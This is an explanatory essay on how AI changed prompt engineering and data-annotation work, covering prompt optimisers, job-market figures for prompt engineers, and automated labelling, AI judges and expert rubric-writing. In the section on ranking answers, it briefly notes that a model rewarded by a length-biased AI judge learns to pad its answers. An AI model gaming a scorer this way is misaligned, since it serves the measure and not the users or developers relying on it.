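On some tests, prompt wording has almost stopped mattering. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored within two points of their usual accuracy whether the prompt gave no instructions, described them as experts, or restricted the answer format. But the strongest models were already getting 97–99% right, so a better prompt could not have raised their scores much.

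### Software that writes prompts

The trial and error of prompt engineering is also easy to automate. A prompt optimiser tries many prompts on a set of sample tasks, scores the results and keeps the prompt that does best.

Battle and Gollapudi compared an early prompt optimiser with 60 hand-written messages, made by combining phrases such as "You are an expert mathematician" and "This will be fun!" They tested three models on four sets of GSM8K problems. The optimiser's prompt had the higher average score in eight of the 12 comparisons and tied in two. The best prompt for one set was one that few prompt engineers would have thought of. It asked the model to plot a course through turbulence and began the model's answer with "Captain's Log, Stardate", as in Star Trek. However, the hand-written messages were combinations of stock phrases, so the study did not test the optimiser against a skilled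 person's best work.

Later optimisers work more like a person revising a draft. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used one of the same name. It runs a simple prompt on a few sample tasks, then gives a language model the prompt, a record of each attempt, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages. The model uses these to identify what went wrong and propose a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It also keeps prompts that are best on only some of the tasks, because they may contain a useful lesson that the best overall prompt lacks.

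In one case the starting prompt was a one-line instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. GEPA expanded it to about a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. GEPA's total gain across Agrawal and colleagues' benchmarks was 13%, more than double that of the previous leading optimiser.

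Results on 2026 models are more modest. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), GEPA started from one-line prompts and raised accuracy on competition maths from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from putting answers in a form that the scoring program could read, rather than from better maths. Neither model improved on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, neither GEPA nor a rival optimiser found a better one. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved a carefully hand-written prompt by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two measures, but made it four and a half times as long.

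An optimiser that only matches a good prompt engineer can still replace much of her work because it costs so little. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, for about $800, or less than $17 per combination. The results included clear gains, no change and some losses, so a sensible user would check the new prompt before adopting it.

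That check needs questions that weren't used for tuning, because an optimiser that tries many prompts on the same sample will find some that do well by luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), edited prompts gained 7.9 points on the tuning questions and 5.2 on new ones. Giummarra and colleagues saw a worse result with GEPA's rival, whose changes improved a score by about 16 points on the tuning questions but lowered it by 3 on new ones. People still have to choose realistic sample tasks, decide what counts as a good result and keep some questions back for a fair test.

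### Does wording still matter?

Models used to be very sensitive to trivial details in prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. This moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on one version of Llama 2. Rephrasing also mattered, with a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for another version, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

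Prompt sensitivity seems to be falling. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found less of it in larger models than in smaller ones from the same series, and less in models trained to follow instructions. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which formatting affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5.

Models are still sensitive to how they are prompted. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) measured how much background text made models more cautious in their decisions. Moving an instruction to give only the answer into a higher-priority message shrank the effect by about 7.5 points on average. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that sensitivity has changed form. Newer models may not need carefully made examples, but they can still react strongly to the requested output format or the available tools. If so, part of the old skill has moved into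 context engineering.

Prompts tested on one model may not work on another, which is a bigger problem for anyone with a collection of them. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined four gains that optimisers had achieved on especially hard groups of examples. None carried over to GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and some became significant losses. Both models were about as accurate as the original model, so the prompts probably failed because they had been fitted to its particular errors.

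*Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a prompt that GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary hand-written prompt scored 53% at writing algebra proofs, and the tuned prompt scored 50%. This is weak evidence because, judging by the scores, each test probably had only 36 questions, so the two prompts differed by one question. On GPT-5.4-mini, the tuned prompt scored 61% and the hand-written one scored 47%.

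Some prompts still help when moved to another model. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) took prompts tuned on three models that answer questions about images and used them unchanged on the newer Qwen3.5-4B. They all beat a prompt that a different optimiser had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B, and came within about 2 to 3.5 points of the best prompt for that model. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), instructions tuned on a smaller model raised the success rate of a larger model in the same family from 72.5% to 80%, though only on one task, matching brackets.

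A plausible explanation is that advice about the task carries over better than tricks for handling a particular model. *APO-DD* (2026) offers some direct support. It used an optimiser to revise Qwen3.5's prompts for separating overlapping conversations in a group chat. The improved task instructions, which included rules such as checking who had spoken to whom before, generally still helped after a switch to Google's Gemma 4. But when the optimiser had also changed how the prompt presented the chat, most results were worse than with the original prompt.

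### What lasts longer

Set phrases, fixed templates and rules that guard against one model's mistakes are the prompting techniques that stop helping soonest. The evidence is strongest for "think step by step" in maths, where dozens of models now do much of the reasoning unasked. Khan's full test on GPT-5 and Anthropic's experience of deleting most of its instructions for Claude Code both support this for strict rules. The case against few-shot examples is weaker, because they still help many models and do harm mainly when they suppress reasoning or impose an unfamiliar style. The evidence that templates stop helping quickly is mostly indirect, because many of the tests moved prompts between models of similar age rather than across generations.

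The skill of stating a goal clearly should become obsolete more slowly. Even a very capable model cannot infer from a bare request whether a company wants its refund emails to be generous or strict. Optimisers don't remove this work, because someone has to turn the goal into a score before GEPA can start. But this claim rests mainly on reasoning, and none of these experiments measured how much a well-stated goal helps across several generations of models. The closest evidence is the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, in which people got better pictures from a newer image generator partly by describing more of what they wanted.

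Supplying facts that the model lacks clearly helps. Khojah and colleagues found that one of the two most useful additions to a coding prompt was the function's signature, which lists the inputs the function should expect. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that contrastive examples also add information the model lacks, which may be why they have kept their value. It is less clear how long people will need to supply such facts, because a coding agent can now open the project's files and read the signature itself. People are most likely to remain necessary for facts nobody has written down, such as which customer is about to leave.

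Checking the result has the least direct evidence, because none of these studies measured how much a human checker adds. Two of them happen to show what can go wrong without one. Khan's first scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, so it would have read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. It misread about 15% of replies before he fixed it. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 one worked example and used a simple program to find its answers, it scored 3%. They then asked the model to state each final answer as a single number, and the same solutions scored 87%. Someone who saw only the first score might have rewritten a prompt that already worked.

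## What happened to the job of prompt engineer?

Prompt engineer became a famous job title in early 2023, and two years later the press was calling it obsolete. Employers had never advertised many prompt engineering jobs, so much of the decline was in publicity. Anthropic was still looking for prompt engineers in 2026, at higher salaries than in 2023, but by then it mostly wanted experienced programmers.

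### From "hottest new job" to "basically obsolete"

In January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian". The base salary was $250,000 to $335,000, and applicants needed only basic programming skills (eFinancialCareers, 2023). By March the range started at $175,000 (Thier, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that contract work paid $200 an hour and that employers often welcomed people who couldn't code. A Washington Post article called the work "Tech's hottest new job" (cited in Willison, 2023), and in May the World Economic Forum ranked it first among the year's new jobs.

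Articles announcing the end of the prompt engineer job appeared almost immediately. CFO Brew published *So long, prompt engineers* in August 2023, and IEEE Spectrum published *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead* in March 2024. *Forget Prompt Engineering* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the Wall Street Journal called the job "basically obsolete" in April 2025.

The Journal cited a Microsoft survey in which prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles that companies were considering. According to Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), a research firm surveyed 31,000 office workers in 31 countries in February and March 2025. It asked them, among other things, what new roles their companies might add over the next 12 to 18 months to make use of AI.

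The ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. Microsoft's report lists only the top ten roles, from AI trainer at 32% to chief AI officer at 27%, and never mentions prompt engineers. Those ten are so close together that a role near the bottom of the full list might have been only slightly less popular. The answers Microsoft reports for this question are from leaders and managers, so the ranking is probably based on well below 31,000 people. Companies that already had a prompt engineer also had no reason to plan for one.

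### How many jobs were there?

The best count of vacancies comes from Vu and Oppenlaender, who collected LinkedIn advertisements on 7 April 2025. They searched 60 countries for the exact title "prompt engineer" and for data engineer, data analyst, data scientist and machine learning engineer. After they removed duplicates, 20,662 advertisements remained, of which 72, or about 0.35%, were for prompt engineers. That is a share of advertisements for these five titles, not of all jobs. The separate counts for each title add up to 22,608 rather than 20,662, but the prompt engineer share is about a third of one percent with either total.

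By then, many employers wanted more than skill with language. The 72 advertisements mentioned Python 33 times and large language models 22 times. Communication and teamwork together made up 44% of the personal skills mentioned, compared with about 39% for the other jobs.

Vu and Oppenlaender also conclude that prompt engineers need far more testing skills than other data and AI workers, but this looks like an accident of their method. Their software grouped skills by similarity of meaning and put testing and prompt engineering in the same group. In the advertisements for prompt engineers, that group contained 47 mentions of prompt engineering and only three of A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions of something on different users.

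A count from one day cannot show whether the number of jobs was rising or falling, but it does suggest that the job was rare when the Journal declared it dead. TechSpot quotes Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, who had seldom seen it as an official title. *Prompt Engineering Jobs Are Obsolete in 2025* (Morgan, 2025) cites a 2023 McKinsey survey that seems to conflict with this, in which 7% of organisations using AI had already hired prompt engineers. Some of those organisations may have been counting people who wrote prompts under another title.

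### A half-life from search figures

Indeed's data on job searches offer a way to put a number on the decline. Morgan relays the figures from the Journal. In January 2023, 2 of every million searches on Indeed in the United States were for prompt engineering jobs. By April 2023 the figure was 144, and by spring 2025 it had settled at 20 to 30. Taking 25 as the later value, 24 months after the peak, the half-life is

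h = 24 / log2(144/25) ≈ 24 / 2.53 ≈ 9.5 months

A later value of 20 gives 8.4 months, and 30 gives 10.6.

This half-life measures jobseekers' interest, which can change differently from the number of jobs. When Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) used the same keywords to count searches and advertisements for AI-related work, it found far fewer searches than advertisements. People may also have stopped looking for prompt engineering jobs because they found out how few there were.

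Two points also cannot show the shape of the decline. The job site Indeed said the searches had reached a plateau, which does not fit a constant half-life. If they fell from 144 to 25 per million in the first six months and then held steady, the half-life during the fall was 2.4 months. A constant half-life of 9.5 months would bring searches down to about 6 per million by December 2026, whereas a plateau would leave them at 20 to 30. The choice of starting point matters even more, because interest measured from January 2023 instead of April had grown more than tenfold by 2025.

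Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, blames the decline mostly on rapid advances in AI. But interest in the job peaked in April 2023, before Meta released Llama 2, and chain-of-thought prompting still greatly improved that model's maths. Interest therefore began to fall while prompting skill still made a large difference, so a fading craze seems a better explanation for the start of the decline. Better models may well have kept interest from recovering.

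### How far did vacancies fall?

Several online sources estimate how far the number of job advertisements for prompt engineers has fallen. They include the job-market site AI Market Pulse, the job board PE Collective, the recruiting company Recrew's *Recruiting Prompt Engineers in 2026* (2026), Roaming Pigs' *The Prompt Engineering Bubble* and a news site's *Prompt Engineering Jobs in 2026*.

| Source | Estimated fall | Period |
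|---|---|---|
| AI Market Pulse | 23% | Since a peak in the third quarter of 2024 |
| AI Market Pulse, on another page | 23% | Since 2025 |
| PE Collective | About 30% | 2024 to 2026 |
| Recrew | About 40% | Since a peak in 2023 |
| Roaming Pigs | 40% | 2024 to 2025 |
| *Prompt Engineering Jobs in 2026* | About 60% | By mid-2025 |

The highest estimate is about 79%. In *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?*, Januschewsky (2026) found this figure on a blog and two lower ones on other blogs, but could not check the method behind any of them.

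None of these numbers is reliable enough to use. The sources give different dates for the peak and different sizes for the fall, and AI Market Pulse gives the same 23% with two different starting points. A third page on AI Market Pulse reports that the role grew from no advertisements in 2022 to thousands in 2026. The range is also too wide to be informative. Over one year, a fall of 23% would mean a half-life of two years and eight months, while a fall of 79% would mean about five months.

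The larger studies with clear methods don't settle the matter. Bloomberry's *What impact is AI having on the job market?* classified nearly 180 million advertisements from company websites by job title. Advertisements for machine learning engineers rose 78% in 2024 and another 40% in 2025, while advertisements as a whole fell 8% in 2025. Bloomberry gives no figure for prompt engineers, possibly because the title was too rare, which is why the study left out at least one other new job. Repeating Vu and Oppenlaender's search would be a simple way to get a better estimate, but the original count was only 72 advertisements, so a difference of a few dozen would look like a dramatic change.

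The job title "prompt engineer" has probably become less common, since nearly all the estimates agree on that, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Did the job die or move?

Some writers treat the job as dead. *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*, by the recruitment and consulting firm Korn Ferry, compares demand for prompt engineers to that for zeppelin pilots. Others think the work moved into broader jobs, especially AI engineering, and into ordinary office work. PE Collective found that job advertisements asking for prompt engineering under any title tripled between 2024 and 2026, while the title "prompt engineer" declined. Jim Fowler, chief technology officer of the insurer Nationwide, described prompting as "a capability within a job title", and Morgan reports that prompting was among the most popular courses in the company's AI training.

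The evidence that AI engineers took over the work is thin, though many people say they did. PE Collective's figure comes from its own job board, where a general boom in AI hiring could have produced much of the increase. Vu and Oppenlaender found 285 mentions of prompt engineering in more than 20,000 advertisements for the four older jobs, so at most about 1.4% of the advertisements asked for it. Judging by what employers mentioned, data scientists and others in those jobs had not absorbed much of the work by April 2025. The study did not cover AI engineers, and Vu and Oppenlaender say their data cannot show whether that job took over.

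Newer jobs are growing. LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution* found that advertisements for forward-deployed engineers, who set up AI systems inside customers' organisations, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000 in a year. Some used titles such as "Applied AI Engineer". Writing prompts is presumably part of this work, but so is connecting a model to a company's databases, which was never a prompt engineer's main task.

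Office jobs that now include prompting are even harder to count. An employer who expects everyone to be able to use a chatbot may not mention it in a job advertisement, just as few employers now ask for typing.

The job has survived under its old name at the companies that make the models. In May 2026, Anthropic advertised a job titled *Prompt Engineer, Agent Prompts & Evals* at $320,000 to $405,000 and asked for at least five years of software engineering experience. The new hire would write system prompts, build tests of the model's behaviour and catch faults before each release. An earlier, undated advertisement, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, offered $250,000 to $375,000 for a quite different job, which involved building a library of good prompts, writing tutorials and advising large customers.

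Programming is not always the main requirement. Anthropic advertised another post, *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer*, at the same salary as the 2026 one, and was willing to consider exceptional prompt writers who knew only basic Python. The duties included writing a guide to each new model's quirks. Every release makes some of this knowledge out of date and creates a need for more, so fast obsolescence helps to keep the job going. In March 2026 Anthropic also advertised for a *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code* (2026) at up to $405,000. Later that year it deleted most of Claude Code's system prompt, which required someone to work out which instructions Claude no longer needed.

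Anthropic's salaries are a poor guide to the rest of the market. In France, the recruiter Silkhom puts average pay for prompt engineers at €49,700, compared with €60,600 for AI engineers and €85,400 for engineers who keep language models running in live products. Prompt engineer is the lowest paid of the twelve AI jobs that Programmez!'s *Prompt Engineer fait de la résistance* (2026) lists from Silkhom's survey. This suggests that someone who can write prompts but not software now has little bargaining power, although the pay gap doesn't measure the value of prompting alone, because the other jobs usually need more technical training.

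The evidence suggests that prompt engineering is a small specialist job rather than a large profession that died out. Most companies never created the position, and those with the strongest reason to employ prompt engineers still do.

### Context, harness, loop and graph engineering

Since 2025, people in the industry have repeatedly announced successors to prompt engineering. The first was context engineering, which Shopify head Tobi Lütke and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy promoted in June 2025. According to Januschewsky, Karpathy objected that "prompt" makes most people think of a short request typed into a chat.

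*Nobody Remembers the Last Future* (Stetskov, 2026) traces what came next. Harness engineering means building the software that runs a model's tools and returns the results to the model. By June 2026 someone online was already dismissing the term as "so last year". On 7 June the engineer Addy Osmani published an essay called "Loop Engineering". A loop is a program that prompts an agent, checks its work and prompts it again until the work passes. On 18 July the developer Peter Steinberger asked whether everyone had moved on to graphs, which specify which agent or step should come next. Hours later Hamel Husain declared loop engineering dead and graph engineering its successor. Both men were at least half joking, but courses in graph engineering soon appeared.

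Context engineering was partly a new label for existing work. Two months before the term caught on, some of the job advertisements that Vu and Oppenlaender collected already listed retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Anthropic still uses both names for one job. In its 2026 advertisement for a prompt engineer, it says it wants "prompt and context engineers". But the work has grown, because an agent that runs for hours collects far more material than a chatbot, and somebody has to decide what it should keep. Harness engineering is also real work, but it is mostly software engineering.

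Loops change more of what a person does. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in June 2026 that he no longer prompted Claude and that his job was to write loops. Someone working this way writes fewer messages and spends more time deciding what counts as finished and how a program can check it. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA had already used the same principle to tune prompts, and by 2026 people were also using it for everyday programming.

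Graph engineering is the least convincing example of a new skill. Four days after Steinberger's question, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, published an article titled "3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph". The company was applying the new name to work its customers were already doing.

Job titles were a loose guide to people's work long before AI. *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026) reports that the advertising company WPP had 55,000 titles for about 100,000 employees until it reviewed what they did and sorted 85% of them into 600 types of role. Loop engineering lasted six weeks, from Osmani's essay to Husain's joke, but a programmer who learned in June how to write a reliable stopping test could still use that skill in August, when online courses in loop engineering were on sale.

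## Which annotation work has gone, and which has grown?

Annotation has employed far more people than prompt engineering, and AI has taken over the easier annotation tasks first. Software now does much of the labelling and ranking that companies used to give to crowds of online workers. Demand has grown for professionals who can write grading rubrics and build realistic tests. But several of the largest layoffs had causes other than automation, and most of the new jobs seem to go to people who were never ordinary annotators.

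### Labelling images and text

The simplest annotation work is labelling, such as outlining pedestrians in a street photograph or marking a comment as abusive. It became mass work around 2008, when researchers began building ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Over about two years they used some 49,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for small tasks. In the mid-2010s, developers of self-driving cars needed many more labelled pictures, and companies such as Scale AI grew by supplying them.

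Meta's *Segment Anything* project (2023) shows how a machine can take over this work in stages. At first, people clicked on objects and a model suggested the outlines. As the researchers retrained the model on the results, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14. Next, the model outlined the objects it was confident about and people added the rest. In the last stage, the model generated outlines without human help, producing over 99% of the 1.1 billion in the finished collection. When professional annotators corrected a sample of these, 94% of the outlines overlapped with their corrected versions by more than 90%.

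Text is even easier to label automatically, because a company's instructions for human labellers can serve as the prompt. The best-known test is *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023). They gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for sorting 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance, and used labels from trained research assistants as the correct answers. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a worker's label cost.

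ChatGPT was also more consistent. On its most predictable setting, two runs agreed about 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained assistants. This is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, since a model that misreads irony will probably misread it the same way twice. Crowd workers were also a weak standard for comparison, because they earn more by working fast and some were already using language models for the work. In another 2023 study, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task had used one.

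### When can AI labels replace human ones?

Consistent errors can do more damage than careless ones. Suppose a researcher is comparing how often people in two towns post rude comments. In each town, 200 of 1,000 comments are rude. An AI labeller finds all of these, but it also marks 80 harmless comments from the first town as rude because it misinterprets a local slang word. Its labels are 96% correct, yet they show a rudeness rate of 28% in the first town and 20% in the second. Careless people would make more mistakes, but if they made them equally often in both towns, they wouldn't create a difference between the two.

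In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to the wrong statistical conclusion in about a third of cases, and labels from small models in about half. Mistakes were more common when the real difference was small. Current models probably do better, but high accuracy alone doesn't rule out the problem.

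Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a model is good enough to label data in place of people. At least three people label the same small sample. The researcher leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model is allowed to do slightly worse because it is much cheaper. If it meets this standard against at least half of the people, the researcher can justify using it for the rest of the data. Some of the models they tried passed on some tasks and failed on others, so a good result on tweets doesn't justify using the same model on medical notes.

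Researchers can also use a small set of human labels to correct a much larger set of AI labels. If people check a random sample of 300 comments and find that the AI overstates the share of rude ones by five percentage points, the researcher can subtract five points from the AI's estimate for the full set. The corrected estimate will have a margin of error. This kind of labelling needs far fewer people than before, but they have to be careful.

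### Ranking answers

In 2022, OpenAI reported that it had hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A year later, Meta had collected over a million comparisons of answers for Llama 2.

AI feedback is one replacement for human annotation. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from December 2022, starts with a short list of written principles. A model drafts answers, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model then produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. These choices train a scoring model, as human rankings would. In the original experiments, people still ranked answers for helpfulness, and the AI judge ranked them only for harmlessness.

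In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model to summarise with human feedback and another with AI feedback. Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained with human feedback to those from a model without this training 73% of the time. The figure for AI feedback was 71%. In conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, the model trained with AI feedback gave harmless ones 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained with human feedback.

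Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, when used to judge answers, agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, AI judges tended to favour longer answers and sometimes favoured whichever answer came first. Asking the judge twice, with the order reversed, exposes the order bias. The length bias is more serious in training, because a model that earns higher scores for longer answers will learn to pad them.

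Another replacement for human annotation needs no judge. In maths, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run the code against a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, this way. The model's accuracy on a hard American maths competition rose from 16% to over 70% without any human rankings or worked solutions. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek first trained the main R1 model on a small set of readable examples that human annotators had helped to tidy.

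Most professional work has no such answer key. In *GDPval*, a 2025 test based on work from 44 occupations, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare pieces of work such as legal briefs and engineering plans. An automatic grader agreed with the experts' choices 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader therefore predicted an expert's choice almost as well as another expert did, though that is a fairly low standard given how often the experts disagreed.

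### Writing model answers

Sample answers used to be among the most expensive data, because a person had to write each one. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford showed that a model could write them cheaply. They started with 175 tasks written by people, had an OpenAI model invent and answer similar ones, and got 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then trained a small Meta model on these examples to produce Alpaca, a passable imitation of the OpenAI model.

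This works best for a developer that is catching up, since a model that copies another's answers will also copy its mistakes. A leading developer has no stronger model to copy, but it can have its own model write many answers to each question, use a checker or an AI judge to select the best, and train on those. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1 this way. The method yields more of the good answers that a model can already produce occasionally, so a person still has to write the answer when the model never produces a good one.

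People therefore still write answers, although the standard has risen. Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes professionals who write an ideal answer and then explain every step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. There is also still work for people without a specialism. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan got an email inviting him to join Mercor's network of "generalist experts", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' reasoning. Horgan (2026) writes in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* that the recruiter cited his books and his long-running column, so even a generalist may now need an impressive CV.

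### Writing rubrics and building tests

A rubric turns an expert's judgement into criteria a machine can apply. For *HealthBench*, published in 2025, OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. A criterion might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance, or subtract them for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion and adds up the points. Its verdicts agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors' agreed with each other.

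The doctors wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about 185 each, and OpenAI can use them to grade any number of later models without asking the doctors again. Unlike rankings of answers, which go out of date as models start giving different kinds of answers, a good rubric keeps its value, but its author is paid only once. The rubric does stop being useful for training when models meet nearly all its criteria, and the developer then needs a harder one.

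AI can also write rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models draft criteria for each question, then used those criteria to train another model. The drafts worked better when the language model could see a good reference answer, which suggests that an expert may only need to supply or approve one answer instead of writing the whole rubric.

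The hardest annotation now involves finding or building tasks that AI agents fail. Dzieza describes "stumpers", requests designed to defeat a particular model, and "world-building", in which lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a team at an invented company. In one project, a team spent several 16-hour days producing emails, meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team used these documents to set tasks for a model working in the simulated office, then wrote rubrics for the tasks the model failed.

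Software can already build some tests for programming agents. A 2025 system called SWE-smith takes working programs, introduces faults that make their existing tests fail, and asks an agent to repair them. It produced 50,000 tasks from 128 software projects. This method won't work for an invented mining company, which has no existing tests for a fault to break. METR recently found that none of the tests its models designed were useful, which also suggests that people still have an advantage in this work.

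### Which layoffs were due to automation?

The largest layoff with an obvious cause had little to do with automation. In April 2026 the data-labelling company Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom worked on a contract that Meta was ending, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Sama tried and failed to get an extension, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. The contract ended about two months after Sama workers said they had seen private footage, some of it sexual, from Meta's smart glasses, Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026) reports. The timing doesn't prove that Meta dropped Sama because of the complaints, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the work had been automated.

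Scale AI's cuts in July 2025 were also mainly for business reasons. The company dismissed 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Bloomberg's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025) reports that the company said it was "streamlining" its data business. Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees* reports that its interim chief executive admitted it had expanded too quickly. Jackson's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025) notes that Scale had also reportedly been losing customers since Meta bought a 49% stake in June. An AI developer might well not want a competitor's partner to see what it was training its models to do.

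OpenAI's stated reason for phasing out its work with Scale has more to do with obsolescence. A spokesperson said in Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025) that OpenAI had been winding the work down for months because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. Scale had built its business on large numbers of contractors doing simple labelling, while OpenAI was now training models to reason and act as agents. If the explanation is accurate, OpenAI had begun to need harder work before the Meta deal.

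The clearest case of falling demand for ordinary annotators is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 12 September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 people who trained its chatbot, Grok. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), citing Business Insider, says the company told them by email that it was shrinking its team of generalist tutors. The cut removed a third of xAI's 1,500 annotators, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators* reports that xAI also announced a tenfold expansion of its team of specialist tutors. The company didn't say whether software would take over the generalists' tasks or whether it no longer wanted them done.

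The tenfold expansion probably didn't happen. xAI recruited specialists in early 2026, including traders and credit analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). By June it had paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Six days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) put the number of experts on the team in the hundreds. Even if xAI had started with only 100 specialists, a tenfold increase would have given it 1,000.

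Automation is a plausible cause of the job cuts at Covalen, a Dublin company that works for Meta. In April 2026 it told staff that more than 700 jobs were at risk. About 500 of these belonged to annotators who checked whether material from Meta's AI models broke the company's rules on dangerous and illegal content, according to WIRED's *'It's Undignified'* (2026). An AI judge in Constitutional AI also compares text with written rules, and one account in the article describes the annotators' job as training the AI to take it over. But Eurofound (2026), the European Union's agency for working conditions, links the cuts to Meta's strategy of relying less on outside suppliers. Covalen had already announced 300 redundancies in late 2025. A company can rely less on suppliers by automating their work, moving it in-house or doing less of it, so the job losses alone don't show how much of the work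 AI had replaced.

The evidence of a plan to automate is more direct at GlobalLogic, which employed people to rate the answers of Google's AI. WIRED reported in September 2025 that internal documents suggested the company was using their ratings to train a system to rate answers automatically. GlobalLogic had recently dismissed more than 200 of these workers, but they were also in a dispute over pay and conditions, so automation may not have been the reason.

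These layoffs are poor evidence of how fast annotation skills lose value. Adding them up would treat the layoffs from Sama's lost contract as if a technical advance had caused them. It would also miss automation that causes no layoffs, as when a developer uses an AI judge from the start and never hires anyone to rank answers.

### The market for expert trainers

Advertised pay for experts is high but varies widely. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October 2026. A month later, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) found platforms recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. A Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* said that in late 2025 Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour for people such as medical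 secretaries, film directors and private detectives, while its competitor Surge AI offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capital partners.

Hourly rates are a poor guide to what people earn. Bloomberg also reported that Mercor was paying out more than $1.5 million a day, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That averages about $250 per person per week if it pays out five days a week, or about $350 if it pays out all seven. At $100 an hour, that is around three hours of work a week. The two figures come from slightly different dates, and a few people earn far more than the average, such as a playwright who told Dzieza he made $10,000 a month. But for most people this looks like occasional work rather than a new profession.

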